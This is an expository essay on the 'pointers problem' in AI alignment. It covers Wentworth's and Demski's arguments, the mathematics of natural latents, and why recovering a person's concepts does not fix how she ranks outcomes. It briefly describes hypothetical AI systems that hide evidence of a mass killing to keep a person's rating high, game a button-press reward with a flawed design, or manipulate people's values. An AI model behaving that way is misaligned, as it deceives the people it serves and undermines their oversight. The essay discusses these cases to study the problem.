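# Whether recovering a person's latent variables is enough to fix what the person values

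## The pointers problem and what would count as solving it

The pointers problem is the question of what the things a person cares about correspond to outside that person's own picture of the world. People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, but they don't observe these directly. They infer from light and sound that there is a tree, or that a friend is happy. Anyone who wants to help a person must work out what that person's concerns refer to, either in the world or in the helper's own picture of it, which may be built from quite different parts.

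The name and most of the literature come from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want, though the helper need not be a machine. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set the problem out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), borrowing the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski. Later mathematical work on "natural latents" gives conditions under which one agent can find another agent's inferred variables in its own model. If those conditions hold and the helper finds the person's variables, whether the helper then knows what the person values depends a good deal on how one defines the pointers problem, and people have used the phrase to mean several things.

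### Observables, latents and uncertainty

An agent's *world model* is its probabilistic model of how the world produces what the agent observes. For example, a sailor's world model might link a certain kind of cloud to wind. An *observable*, written X, is a variable whose value the agent can read directly, like the number on a thermometer. A *latent*, written Λ, is a variable in the model that the agent infers. Intelligence is a common example in statistics textbooks. Nobody measures it directly, but its proxies rise and fall together, and a single hidden variable accounts for that.

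Latents are far more common than the textbook example suggests, since in this usage almost every concept in a working world model is one. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an introduction to this line of work, uses the example of a ball. A toddler receives a stream of visual and tactile data, which her brain compresses into "this ball", dropping nearly all the information about its atoms. So even a ball she can see is a latent. The general concept of a ball (roughly round, flies as a unit, bounces or rolls) is even further from the data.

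Two variables x₁ and x₂ are *conditionally independent* given a third, λ, if learning one doesn't help predict the other once λ is known: P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ). For example, if a die has an unknown bias, each six makes another six more likely because it is evidence about the bias. But for someone who already knows the bias, earlier rolls don't help predict later ones.

*Conditional entropy*, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one learns X, usually in bits:

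H(Y|X) = − Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y | x)

H(Y | X) is zero exactly when X determines Y. If nine in ten smiling people are happy and nine in ten frowning people are unhappy, then H(happiness | face) is about 0.47 bits. The face is informative but leaves real doubt about whether the person is happy.

The die also shows that good prediction does not determine which latents an agent uses. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) point out that one agent can model the rolls as caused by a hidden bias, while another models them as a string of rolls with complicated correlations and no hidden variable, and both make identical predictions. If the first agent cared about the bias, the second would have no variable for it in its model. Wentworth and Lorell add that, in practice, minds mostly seem to settle on quite similar latents, and they treat when and why this happens as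 a separate research programme.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth uses a textbook agent as a stand-in for a person. It has a causal world model, meaning a network of variables with arrows for what influences what, and it picks the action a that maximises

E[u(Λ) | do(A = a)]

Here u is the *evaluation*, the function that assigns a worth to each state of the latents the agent cares about. The "do" means that the agent sets the action rather than just observing it. The expectation E averages over the ways the world might be, weighted by the agent's probabilities. He also gives the agent a clean boundary between itself and the world, which real people lack.

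Nobody in this debate thinks a brain is literally such a machine. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* claims only that a probabilistic model often approximates an agent's behaviour well, and does so better the more selection pressure the agent has been under. Wentworth does not need even this claim, because if the pointers problem already arises for an agent with no biases or confusion, then human irrationality is not its source.

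The problem comes from two features of u. Its inputs are mostly latents, since people care about rocks, cars and other people, and hardly at all about photon counts. It also takes the *actual* values of those latents. A person who wants her husband to be happy wants him to actually be happy, not just to see signs of it. She cares about u(Λ), but she can only compute the estimate E[u(Λ) | X] from her observations. The two can differ forever. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave one's name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver leaves the name off, the customer has not got what he wanted, and he may never find out.

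In his main illustration of what goes wrong, an AI tries to learn a person's preferences by showing her pictures from different possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. She would much prefer the world without it, but the pictures don't draw her attention to the killing, so she ranks the two worlds about the same. The pictures from a few other worlds happen to include news footage of mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she dislikes mass killings that appear on the news.

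Suppose a person values a world at 1 if it is free of mass killing and 0 otherwise. She believes that one world in ten contains a mass killing, and that graves will appear in the pictures from 30 per cent of those worlds. When she sees graves, her rating, which is her estimate of the world's value, is 0. When she sees none, the probability of a killing drops to 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7 per cent, and her rating is 0.93. In a world with visible graves, preventing the killing would raise her rating from 0 to 0.93. Keeping the graves out of the pictures would raise it by the same amount, as long as she doesn't suspect the selection, and is probably easier. A system that optimises her rating therefore has no reason to prevent the killing instead of hiding the graves.

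Instead of using pictures, the AI could describe the actions open to it and have the person rank those. Wentworth thinks this would work only for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited computing power. People cannot trace all the effects of an action, and where they can, their models may predict the wrong ones. Some actions will not fit into the person's model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model. Also, a model normally counts as accurate when it predicts sense data well, but this method needs a model that is accurate about the latents, and it isn't obvious what that means if a latent has no counterpart in the world.

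If the helper predicts with the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but a better model may not contain the inputs to the person's evaluation. Jacob Steinhardt had argued earlier that a person's value function is a latent in the AI's model and so is sensitive to errors in that model. Wentworth replies that the problem is more fundamental, because the *inputs* to the value function are latents in the person's model, which the AI's designers cannot choose.

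He therefore defines the pointers problem as saying which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latents in the agent's model, if any do. A solution must also say what "correspond" means precisely enough that a machine could aim at it. The word "pointer" reflects how a latent seems to the agent. It feels like a thing out in the world that the agent can learn about, rather than a variable in a model, and the problem is to say what that thing is.

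Wentworth does not claim that every latent variable in a person's model corresponds to something in the world. People can have a concept of a perpetual motion machine, and some have cared about the happiness of ghosts. He even calls it a type error to talk of one's values "actually being satisfied" outside one's own model. This is in tension with his insistence that people care about the actual state of things, and he presents that tension as the problem itself. But "tree" plainly does refer to something in the world. An alien with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree yields information about the next, so the person who named the pattern did not simply invent it.

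One reviewer of the post judged the question important but not especially novel. De Blanc had already described an "ontological crisis", in which a single agent changes its *ontology* (the stock of variables its model is built from) and must carry its goals over to the new one. Wentworth's version involves two agents. The reviewer's more substantive complaint was that Wentworth leaves out learning. A person has something closer to a prior, a spread of credence over many hypotheses about the world, than a single fixed model, and her utility has to make sense under each hypothesis. That seems right, and it softens the paradox of values defined inside a wrong model, but we still need an account of how one evaluation applies to all the hypotheses.

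Wentworth concludes that "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part." If he is right, finding a person's latent variables is the hard conceptual work, and learning how the person evaluates them is comparatively routine. The post does a lot to show that the pointers part is hard, but much less to show that the values part is easy.

### Valuing what one never thinks about

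An obvious objection to the picture so far is that a person's mind is too small to represent the whole world. It is unclear how her evaluation could depend on the happiness of billions of people, most of whom she will never think about.

Wentworth's answer borrows *lazy evaluation* from computer programming. A program can represent an infinite list in a small amount of memory by storing a rule for generating the list and computing each entry only when it is needed. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a few lines of code that define the factorial function in terms of itself. Unrolled, those lines describe an infinite causal diagram. A world model can similarly store reusable rules about people, cities and weather, which the agent applies to a particular person or city when a question comes up.

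The evaluation can also be lazy. Suppose it is a sum over many parts of the world, u = Σ fᵢ(Λᵢ), and a decision affects only Λ₃. To choose well, the agent needs only f₃(Λ₃) for each option, because the other terms are the same whichever option it picks. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone ordering lunch. His expected utility in principle includes his father's collection of old milk bottles and any tiny dragons future genetic engineers may breed, but in practice he only has to compare a lamb karahi with a sisig burrito, and the difference between those two barely affects anything beyond lunch.

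A person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking of him. Her rule "people's happiness matters" covers him, but she never needs to apply it to him because she can't predict how her actions affect him.

This means that anyone hoping to read off a person's values will not find a finished table of them in her head. In a comment on a later post by Demski, Wentworth went further, saying that people probably never evaluate their values at all and only compare options that differ in fairly simple ways. The evaluation is then something like a disposition, fixed, if at all, by what the rules would return if somebody ran them. Her choices therefore also give little evidence about the terms she never has reason to compute.

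### Several problems under one name

Conversations about Wentworth's post convinced Demski that different readers took different problems to be the main one. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates five problems. Demski puts Goodhart's law behind all five, and takes it as an argument that an approximate value function is almost never good enough once something optimises it hard.

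People lack the processing power to evaluate options properly, so even a perfect copy of human judgement would be a poor target. A system that searched for worlds that look good to people would find them, whether or not those worlds were good. An alternative target is a person's amplified values, the conclusions she would reach if she could evaluate her values more precisely than she can, but it is hard to say what that would mean. Proposals include having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and asking what people would want if they knew more and were somewhat smarter.

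Nobody can write out human values in full, so designers would have to give a system a small amount of information that "points at" human values and leads it to learn the rest. In machine learning terms, the question is which loss function to train on.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. Human behaviour does not single out one set of values. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that even a preference for simple explanations does not remove this ambiguity, and that a learner can infer the right values with the sign flipped.

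In an ontology mismatch, a helper could know a person's values exactly and still not know how to serve them, because those values refer to variables that the helper's model lacks. Demski's example is an AI that understands every symptom and mechanism of depression but has no single variable for it.

*Wireheading and manipulation.* A system that aims to satisfy human values while still unsure what they are has an incentive to change them into values that are easier to satisfy. Demski considers this problem mostly independent of ontology mismatch but thinks compressed pointers tend to cause it.

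Demski reads Wentworth as mainly describing ontology mismatch, with some amplification mixed in. The example of the under-the-radar killing supports that reading. The person's inability to inspect a whole world is an amplification problem, but the post's central question is what her latents correspond to in a model built from other parts, which is a mismatch problem.

The two also disagree about what a solution would look like. Wentworth would find the best translation between the two models and have the AI serve the translated values. Demski calls this "close but not quite right". There may be no good translation, and in that case he would want the system to fail gracefully rather than use the least bad one. He prefers to start from the person being helped, who can ask whether, *by the lights of her own model*, the AI's estimates track the true value of the thing she cares about. The test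 is not whether the AI agrees with her estimates, since an AI could pass that test by fooling her. She may well come to trust the AI's estimate over her own, as a patient may trust a distinguished specialist.

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Demski argued that how to handle a mismatch depends on the person's preferences, so theorists should not impose a correspondence. Wentworth conceded that some cases have no obviously correct treatment, but he still expected a general method to exist, provided it could return "no match" in the bad cases instead of a wrong answer. Both accept that some latent variables will fail to translate, and both want the failure to be visible. They differ on whether to use the person's own standards from the start or only when translation fails.

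Gunnar Zarncke's overview, *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (2026), still lists the pointers problem as an unsolved part of value learning. It treats *whom* a person's values apply to, for instance whether digital minds count, as a separate question, though people often combine the two. The overview is one person's account, and a language model helped write its summaries, so it is weak evidence of what the field believes.

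### Finding a variable and caring about it

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, challenged the scope of the problem in the discussion under Wentworth's post. He said an advanced AI will very likely understand what people mean by their English words, and even what wiser versions of those people would want the words to refer to. He asked why that doesn't solve the pointers problem.

Wentworth answered that the AI has to do what someone means, not just know it. Suppose designers train a system to maximise how often a man presses a button, and he promises to press it if the system designs him a fusion power generator. The system may know exactly what he wants and still give him a design with nasty side effects that he won't notice until after he has pressed the button.

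Ngo accepted the example but denied that it was about pointers. Wentworth had defined the problem as finding the variables that correspond to a person's latents, and an English sentence may do that. Making an agent *care* about those variables is a separate problem, which Ngo suggested calling the motivation problem. He imagined an alien that, after a long conversation, shares our concept of human happiness but is wholly indifferent to it. Unlike a child's concept of ghosts, the alien's concept has a referent.

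Another participant, Adam Shimi, doubted the premise because an AI's concept of a fusion generator might leave out everything except efficient fusion, while the person's concept includes the safety features. That worry has since become somewhat weaker. A commenter writing after the release of GPT-4 observed that when someone asks such a system to pass the butter, it picks out the butter on the table rather than butter further away. This is decent evidence that a machine has *some* internal variable close to the ordinary concept, but weaker evidence about unusual cases, where two concepts that match in everyday situations could still differ.

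Wentworth ended the exchange by revising what the pointers problem covers. He argued that a matching variable inside the AI shows only that a pointer is possible in principle, because people still need to know which variable it is. He defined the problem as the part of alignment that involves specifying what one means well enough that a system that reliably followed specifications would do the right thing. The problem does not include getting a system to follow the specification.

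That is a sensible line to draw, but it leaves part of the problem to be solved separately. The definition in the post concerns only the correspondence between latents. A specification good enough to act on must also state how the person ranks the states of those latents, and Wentworth says that it must match what people want along every relevant dimension. So "the pointers problem" has a narrow sense, which covers only the variables, and a wide sense, which also covers the evaluation. A solution to the narrow problem can easily be mistaken for a solution to the wide one.

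### Three tasks

It helps to write down what a successful helper would be doing. Let Z stand for the variables in the helper's model, and let g be a function of them whose output plays the part of the person's latent Λ. The helper should then choose the action that maximises

E[u(g(Z)) | do(A = a)]

with the probabilities now coming from the helper's better model. Three things have to be in place before this can happen, and "solving the pointers problem" has at one time or another meant each of them.

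**Finding the variables** means finding g. Demski's ontology mismatch and Wentworth's official definition both fall under this problem. A solution also has to include a way to tell when no suitable g exists.

**Finding the evaluation over the latent variables** means finding u. Most of the identifiability problem arises in this step. Amplification also belongs here, because a lazy evaluator has never worked out most of u for herself.

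**Getting a system to act on it** means building a machine that maximises this expression and not, say, the number of button presses. This is Ngo's motivation problem. Manipulation also belongs mostly to this task. Compressed pointers belong to both this task and the previous one, because a training signal has to convey what people want and also instil it in the system.

The third task is clearly separate from the other two. The indifferent alien has the right variable and lacks only the motive, and it would stay indifferent even if it also had a complete account of how people weigh happiness against other things. The second task depends on the first, but not the reverse, because without g there is nothing for u to be a function of. Wentworth compares learning a function of someone's latents without having the latents to learning to imitate grep, a program that searches text, without access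 to any text.

The dependence in the other direction is much less clear. A helper who has g knows which distinctions the person draws. Neither Wentworth's argument nor Demski's list establishes whether that also fixes how she ranks the things she distinguishes, or at least narrows the possible rankings enough for ordinary evidence to determine hers.

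## When a person's latents can be recovered from another model

The first of the three tasks is to find g, a function of the helper's variables that corresponds to the person's latent. Nothing so far guarantees that such a function exists. Two agents can predict the same die rolls equally well even if only one of them has a variable for the die's bias. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general point in 1975 that two theories can agree on every testable prediction yet share no internal structure.

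In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's problem and ask which latents avoid it. They note that in practice, different minds seem to converge on many of the same concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers find structures inside neural networks that people recognise, and engineers can often merge separately trained networks. But this evidence is about what usually happens. Someone who hands her concerns over to a very different mind would like to know when a match is certain, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorems give conditions for that.

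### Two agents and two observables

Take two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice can stand for the person and Bob for the helper. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂, and the agents give every combination of values the same probability:

P(x₁, x₂) under Alice's model = P(x₁, x₂) under Bob's model

Alice and Bob may disagree about anything else. Alice has a latent Λᴬ and Bob has a latent Λᴮ, and either can consist of many variables. Each latent has to explain all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂, as people usually want from a model of how data came about.

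Alice wants to know, without inspecting Bob, whether Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the state of Bob's latent could work out the state of hers. The function therefore has to exist for any latent Bob might use that explains the dependence. If it exists, it is the g that the helper needs.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if the observables are conditionally independent given Λ, as die rolls are given the die's bias. It satisfies *redundancy* if each observable alone is enough to determine it. That is, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

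Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

or, in terms of entropy, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium in a closed container. X₁ and X₂ are the molecule-by-molecule states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates agree, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates, because molecular motion is chaotic and, once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give practically no information about the details of the other.

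A mediator has to include everything the two observables share, even partially, while a redundant latent can include only what they share completely. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post by the same researchers, gives examples of latents that meet only one of these conditions. Whether the gas is above 50 °C is redundant, because it can be determined from either chunk, but it contains too little information to mediate. Someone who knows only that the gas is above 50 °C, and then finds one chunk at 90 °C, learns more about the other chunk. The temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll does mediate, but it isn't redundant, because the die roll can't be determined from either chunk.

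The two observables can be in different places or at different times. A single system at two times works if some feature of it persists while the rest gets scrambled. If someone keeps shaking a sealed jar of marbles, the arrangement now doesn't help you predict the arrangement in an hour, but you can count the marbles in either one.

### A mediator determines any redundant latent

By Theorem 1, if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. *Natural Latents: The Math* compares the mediator to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Any information available at both ends must have come through the pipe, so someone watching the pipe knows it too.

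Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, but the exact case takes only a few lines. Given any value of the mediator Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. Λ′ therefore has exactly one value for each value of Λ.

Real cases are approximate, and the theorem allows for this. For two observables, the error in mediation is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the average number of bits that one observable still reveals about the other once Λ is known. The errors in redundancy are the entropies H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). The uncertainty left over is at most the sum of the three:

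H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias. Carol initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

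Mediation holds exactly, because once Carol knows the bias, one batch doesn't help her predict the other. The first batch also determines its own median exactly, but the second determines it only approximately. If the second batch has 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too, but if it has 503, this is much less certain. Averaged over every possible number of heads, the remaining uncertainty about the median is about 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way. The bias is that close to one half about 6 per cent of the time, and in those cases the median is nearly a toss-up, with about one bit of uncertainty.

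The paper counts this redundancy error twice and concludes that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. That is small compared with the full bit of uncertainty about the median for someone who knows nothing about the coin. The inequality above gives 0.058 bits, because one of its redundancy terms is zero. The true figure is lower still, roughly 0.04 bits if we approximate the number of heads by a bell curve.

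A latent in one model can determine a latent in another without the reverse being true. If Carol cares about which side the coin favours and her helper's model contains the bias, he can find what she cares about. If she cares about the bias and his model contains only the median, he can't, because a median of heads fits a bias of 0.6 as well as one of 0.9. The median also fails the mediation condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that it is enough.

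### Two natural latents always match

Suppose Λᴬ and Λᴮ are both natural latents over the same observables. Λᴬ mediates and Λᴮ is redundant, so Λᴬ determines Λᴮ by Theorem 1. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that Λᴮ determines Λᴬ. The two latents are therefore isomorphic, meaning that each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other, although the agents may name the values differently. If Alice calls a value "hot" and Bob calls it "state 7", the names can be matched because both agents apply them to the same states of the gas.

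A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell think this may help explain why concepts converge. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel would benefit from keeping the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input would benefit from tracking what its inputs share. They expect this of optimised systems but don't prove it.

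Part of the mathematics dates to 1973, when Gács and Körner looked for the highest-entropy variable that one can compute from either X₁ or X₂ alone, as *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) recounts. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) shows that this "common part" is unique up to relabelling. To find it, one can draw a dot for each possible value of X₁ and of X₂, and join two dots if the values can occur together. The joined dots form clusters, and the common part records which cluster contains the actual pair of values.

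For example, let A, B and C be three fair coin tosses, and let X₁ be the pair (A, B) and X₂ the pair (A, C). The drawing has two clusters, one for each outcome of A, so A is the common part. A also mediates, because the two observables share nothing else. The common part does not always mediate. According to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), it mediates exactly when its entropy equals the mutual information between X₁ and X₂, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. An exact natural latent exists in just those cases.

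Often no exact natural latent exists. If every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, their common part is a constant, which mediates between them only if they were already independent. Approximate natural latents are more common, but they need enough data on each side. Two single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. With 500 flips on each side, the bias is close to being a natural latent. The flips still only estimate the bias, so it is a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent with weaker guarantees.

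In the exact case, the common part depends only on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and Alice and Bob agree on those. So once Bob knows which two observables Alice's natural latent is about, he can compute it from his own predictions without examining her model.

### When translation is guaranteed

Theorem 2 shows that, given the shared predictions and the two mediating latents, Alice can be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ if and only if Λᴬ is natural.

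The "if" half follows from Theorem 1. Bob's latent mediates by assumption and Alice's is redundant, so Bob's determines Alice's. Bob's latent does not have to be natural, and it can carry any amount of extra detail and still determine Alice's.

The "only if" half follows because Bob can use any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. X₁ itself qualifies, since once Bob knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Bob could therefore use X₁ as his latent, so if the guarantee holds, X₁ must determine Λᴬ. He could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Λᴬ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition, and since Alice's latent Λᴬ already mediates, it is natural.

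The three coins show how the guarantee fails without redundancy. Suppose Alice's latent is the pair (A, B). It mediates, but it isn't redundant because X₂ doesn't reveal B. Bob may be using (A, C), which mediates just as well and supports the same predictions. His latent contains no information about how B landed, so if Alice cares about B, Bob can't recover it from his latent.

The "only if" half shows merely that a non-natural latent isn't guaranteed to be recoverable from every possible Bob's model. The proof relies on odd Bobs, who treat a raw observable as their whole explanation. A helper that learned about the world in much the way Alice did may well have her non-natural latents too. Wentworth and Lorell say that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints", and facts about how real helpers learn would be further constraints. The "if" half is more useful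 for the pointers problem because it holds however strange the helper is.

Wentworth and Lorell also apply the result to scientific theories. Alice can be an earlier theory and Bob a later one that predicts the same two parts of the world using new latents. Whatever new latents the later theory uses, the earlier theory's natural latents carry over, much as Newtonian gravity survives in general relativity as a limiting case. Bob could also be Alice after she changes her mind about what the world is made of, which is the ontological crisis that de Blanc described.

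In *Math for AI safety*, a survey of the field for other mathematicians, Lionel Levine (2026) asks whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that human minds can't express. He calls natural latents "a first answer" and pairs them with Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which addresses the same question.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems are short because the assumptions do a lot of the work. They are as follows.

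- Both agents have probabilistic models, and they give X₁ and X₂ the same joint distribution. They can have learned from different sources and can disagree about other things. But they need some observables in common, and that isn't a formality. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that today's language models have learned mostly from human text rather than from the physical world, so it is not obvious what they observe in common with a person looking at a tree.
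- They agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* complained that the researchers never make clear how to pick these variables out of a general stream of data.
- Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. If his model leaves part of the connection between them unexplained, the missing part may be what Alice cares about.
- Alice's latent mediates between the same two observables.
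- Alice's latent is redundant, so each observable settles it alone. This asks a good deal of the world. A face that leaves 0.47 bits of doubt about whether a friend is happy falls well short of it.
- Where mediation and redundancy hold only approximately, the errors are small. The proven bound also gets worse as the number of observables grows, so it is better to treat 1,000 die rolls as two halves than as 1,000 separate observables. And these are errors in the two conditions only. If the agents' distributions differ even slightly, the match can fail.

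This list doesn't cover actions. The agents agree on how X₁ and X₂ behave when nobody interferes with them, but a helper will interfere. If Bob puts a heater beside one chunk of the gas, the two chunks no longer share a single temperature for Alice's latent to track.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because Bob's latent can contain the information in Alice's without him having a separate variable for it. The same reviewer imagined an agent with so much computing power that it replaces the concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The catalogue still determines whether something is a tree, and the theorems still hold. But someone searching the agent's model for "tree" would have to reconstruct the concept from the entries. The reviewer thought this was fine for communication but less satisfactory for anyone trying to interpret the model from outside.

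### What natural latents are supposed to do for values

*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a post from May 2024, gives the research programme's own case for applying these results to values. In its running example, Alice thinks of some numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them equally well with a large, messy neural network. If a researcher finds activity inside the network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, Alice knows that this activity encodes the die's bias, possibly along with other things. If the researcher can also estimate the activity from either set of a hundred numbers alone, it is approximately isomorphic to the bias. So Alice can learn something about the inside of a system she doesn't understand by checking two statistical properties.

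The post then discusses the pointers problem, using friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime as examples of what people care about. To learn and pursue such values, a system needs its own internal version of the concepts, and it also has to connect its goals to that version. The post claims that natural latents help with the first requirement by letting researchers "establish isomorphism in at least some cases."

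According to the post, these cases don't yet include the things on its list, and the natural latent conditions are a fairly low-level tool. Its authors expect everyday concepts such as cars, trees, rolling and orange-ness to rest on natural latents, but in more complicated structures with several latents and several sets of conditions. When they wrote the post, they were still trying to prove such a result for a relatively simple model of clusters. They planned to build up from there to the kinds of concepts people use, while keeping the guarantees.

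Even if that plan succeeds, it provides only part of what the helper needs. Of the three tasks, the post claims progress on finding g, and its remark about wiring goals into the right structure concerns getting a system to act. It says that a faithful learner of human values must *also* learn human concepts, which assumes that the learner can find out how people rank the states of those concepts. Neither the theorems nor the argument for using them includes the evaluation u.

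Wentworth and Lorell note in the 2025 paper that two agents who want to communicate can look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. The theorems then ensure that a translation exists in principle, but the agents still have to do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents". The world contains many pairs of observables, and each pair may have its own natural latent. When Alice says that she wants it warmer, she may mean the air in the room, the bath or the baby's bottle. Bob can recover the temperature of each one perfectly, but he can't use the theorems to work out which one she means.

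The example of the babies suggests this work can be manageable. If natural latents cut the candidates for a word down to about a thousand, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single one out, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A helper who can ask Alice questions, or watch what she points at, could plausibly get that much information from her. But he would have to get it from her behaviour, because the probabilities they share are the same whichever temperature she meant.

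## What a recovered latent leaves undecided about value

Suppose Alice's latents are all exactly natural, and Bob has recovered every one without error. Nobody expects this in practice, but the case is useful because better recovery can't supply whatever Bob still doesn't know about Alice's values.

### Rewriting the evaluation

Write Λ for Alice's latent and Λ′ for Bob's version of it. The two are isomorphic, so Λ′ = φ(Λ) for some function φ that has an inverse, φ⁻¹. If Alice's evaluation is u, Bob can define

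u′(Λ′) = u(φ⁻¹(Λ′))

Bob translates a state from his own terms back into Alice's and gives it the value she would. Since u′ and u assign the same value to every state, Bob can use his own, better predictions and still maximise what Alice cares about. If Bob has φ, Alice's evaluation makes sense in his model too, which addresses the worry in *The Pointers Problem* that a person's evaluation may make no sense outside her own model.

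However, the derivation uses no facts about u. Any other function v of the same states could replace u, and v(φ⁻¹(Λ′)) would make just as much sense in Bob's terms. Every evaluation Alice might have over the states of Λ has exactly one counterpart over the states of Λ′, so Bob can express her actual evaluation but can't tell from the derivation which one it is.

Alice could have a twin with the same world model but the opposite evaluation, −u, who dreads whatever Alice hopes for. The natural latent conditions involve only probabilities, so the twins have the same natural latents, and Bob recovers both sets with the same φ. Any method that uses only those probabilities must give him the same answer about what each twin values, and that answer will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

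Recovering Λ does narrow the candidates for u. If u is a function of Λ, then Alice is indifferent between any two worlds where Λ is in the same state. If all she cares about in a room is its temperature, Bob can ignore where each molecule of air is, which accounts for nearly every difference between possible rooms. But he still doesn't know whether she wants the room warmer or colder.

### Four states and 24 rankings

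Suppose Alice cares about two latents, whether her brother is healthy and whether he is well off. Each has two values, so there are four joint states: healthy and rich, healthy and poor, ill and rich, ill and poor. She could rank these from best to worst, without ties, in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Bob has recovered both latents perfectly, and all 24 rankings are still open. (If she can be indifferent between some of the states, there are 75.)

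Some of the 24 rankings look absurd, such as one in which Alice would most like her brother to be ill and poor. Bob would be sensible to bet against that ranking, but only because he knows how sisters usually feel about their brothers, and he could have recovered both latents without that knowledge.

A ranking is also not enough when outcomes are uncertain. The first column of numbers below comes from an example in *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013), and the second gives another evaluation with the same ranking.

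| Brother's situation | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and rich | 5 | 3 |
| Healthy and poor | 2 | 2 |
| Ill and rich | 1 | 1 |
| Ill and poor | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the brother can keep a job that leaves him healthy and poor, or join a venture that is equally likely to leave him healthy and rich or ill and poor. The job is worth 2 on both evaluations, but the venture is worth 2.5 on the first and 1.5 on the second. Bob should therefore encourage him to join if the first evaluation is right and discourage him if the second is. Bacchus and Grove note that an evaluation of N states has N − 2 free numbers, because the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect any decision. With four states, Bob has two numbers to find.

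Bob might still be missing three things. He needs to match the *labels*, so that he knows which of his values corresponds to which of Alice's. In the exact case, the theorems provide this match. He also needs a *selection* of latents, because Alice won't care about every one he can recover, and *weights* for how she trades the selected latents off against each other.

### Why the labels match

Knowing that two variables are isomorphic can be almost useless. The four seasons are isomorphic to the four suits in a pack of cards, and there are 24 ways to pair them up. If Bob knew only that some one-to-one pairing existed between his states and Alice's, even a complete list of her preferences would be no use to him.

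The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a similar problem about knowledge of the physical world. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the things we don't perceive, not their intrinsic character. Two systems have the same structure if you can pair up their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) uses the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If you draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, though dots and lines are nothing like people and their acquaintance with each other.

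Newman's objection is that any collection of things has any structure you like under some relation, provided it has the right number of members. He illustrates this with four objects named a, α, β and γ. Suppose the required structure links one object to each of the other three and has no other links. The relation "have names from different alphabets" gives the objects this structure. So if all we know is that the world has a certain structure under *some* relation, we know only how many things it contains. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains, the existence of such a relation then follows by logic, whereas we should have to learn about the external world by looking.

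Newman rejects the obvious repair of counting only the important relations, because we would have to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they connect. But he allows that in a related case, where a set of abstract laws may be true of many different sets of objects, we can prefer the interpretation that involves our own perceptions.

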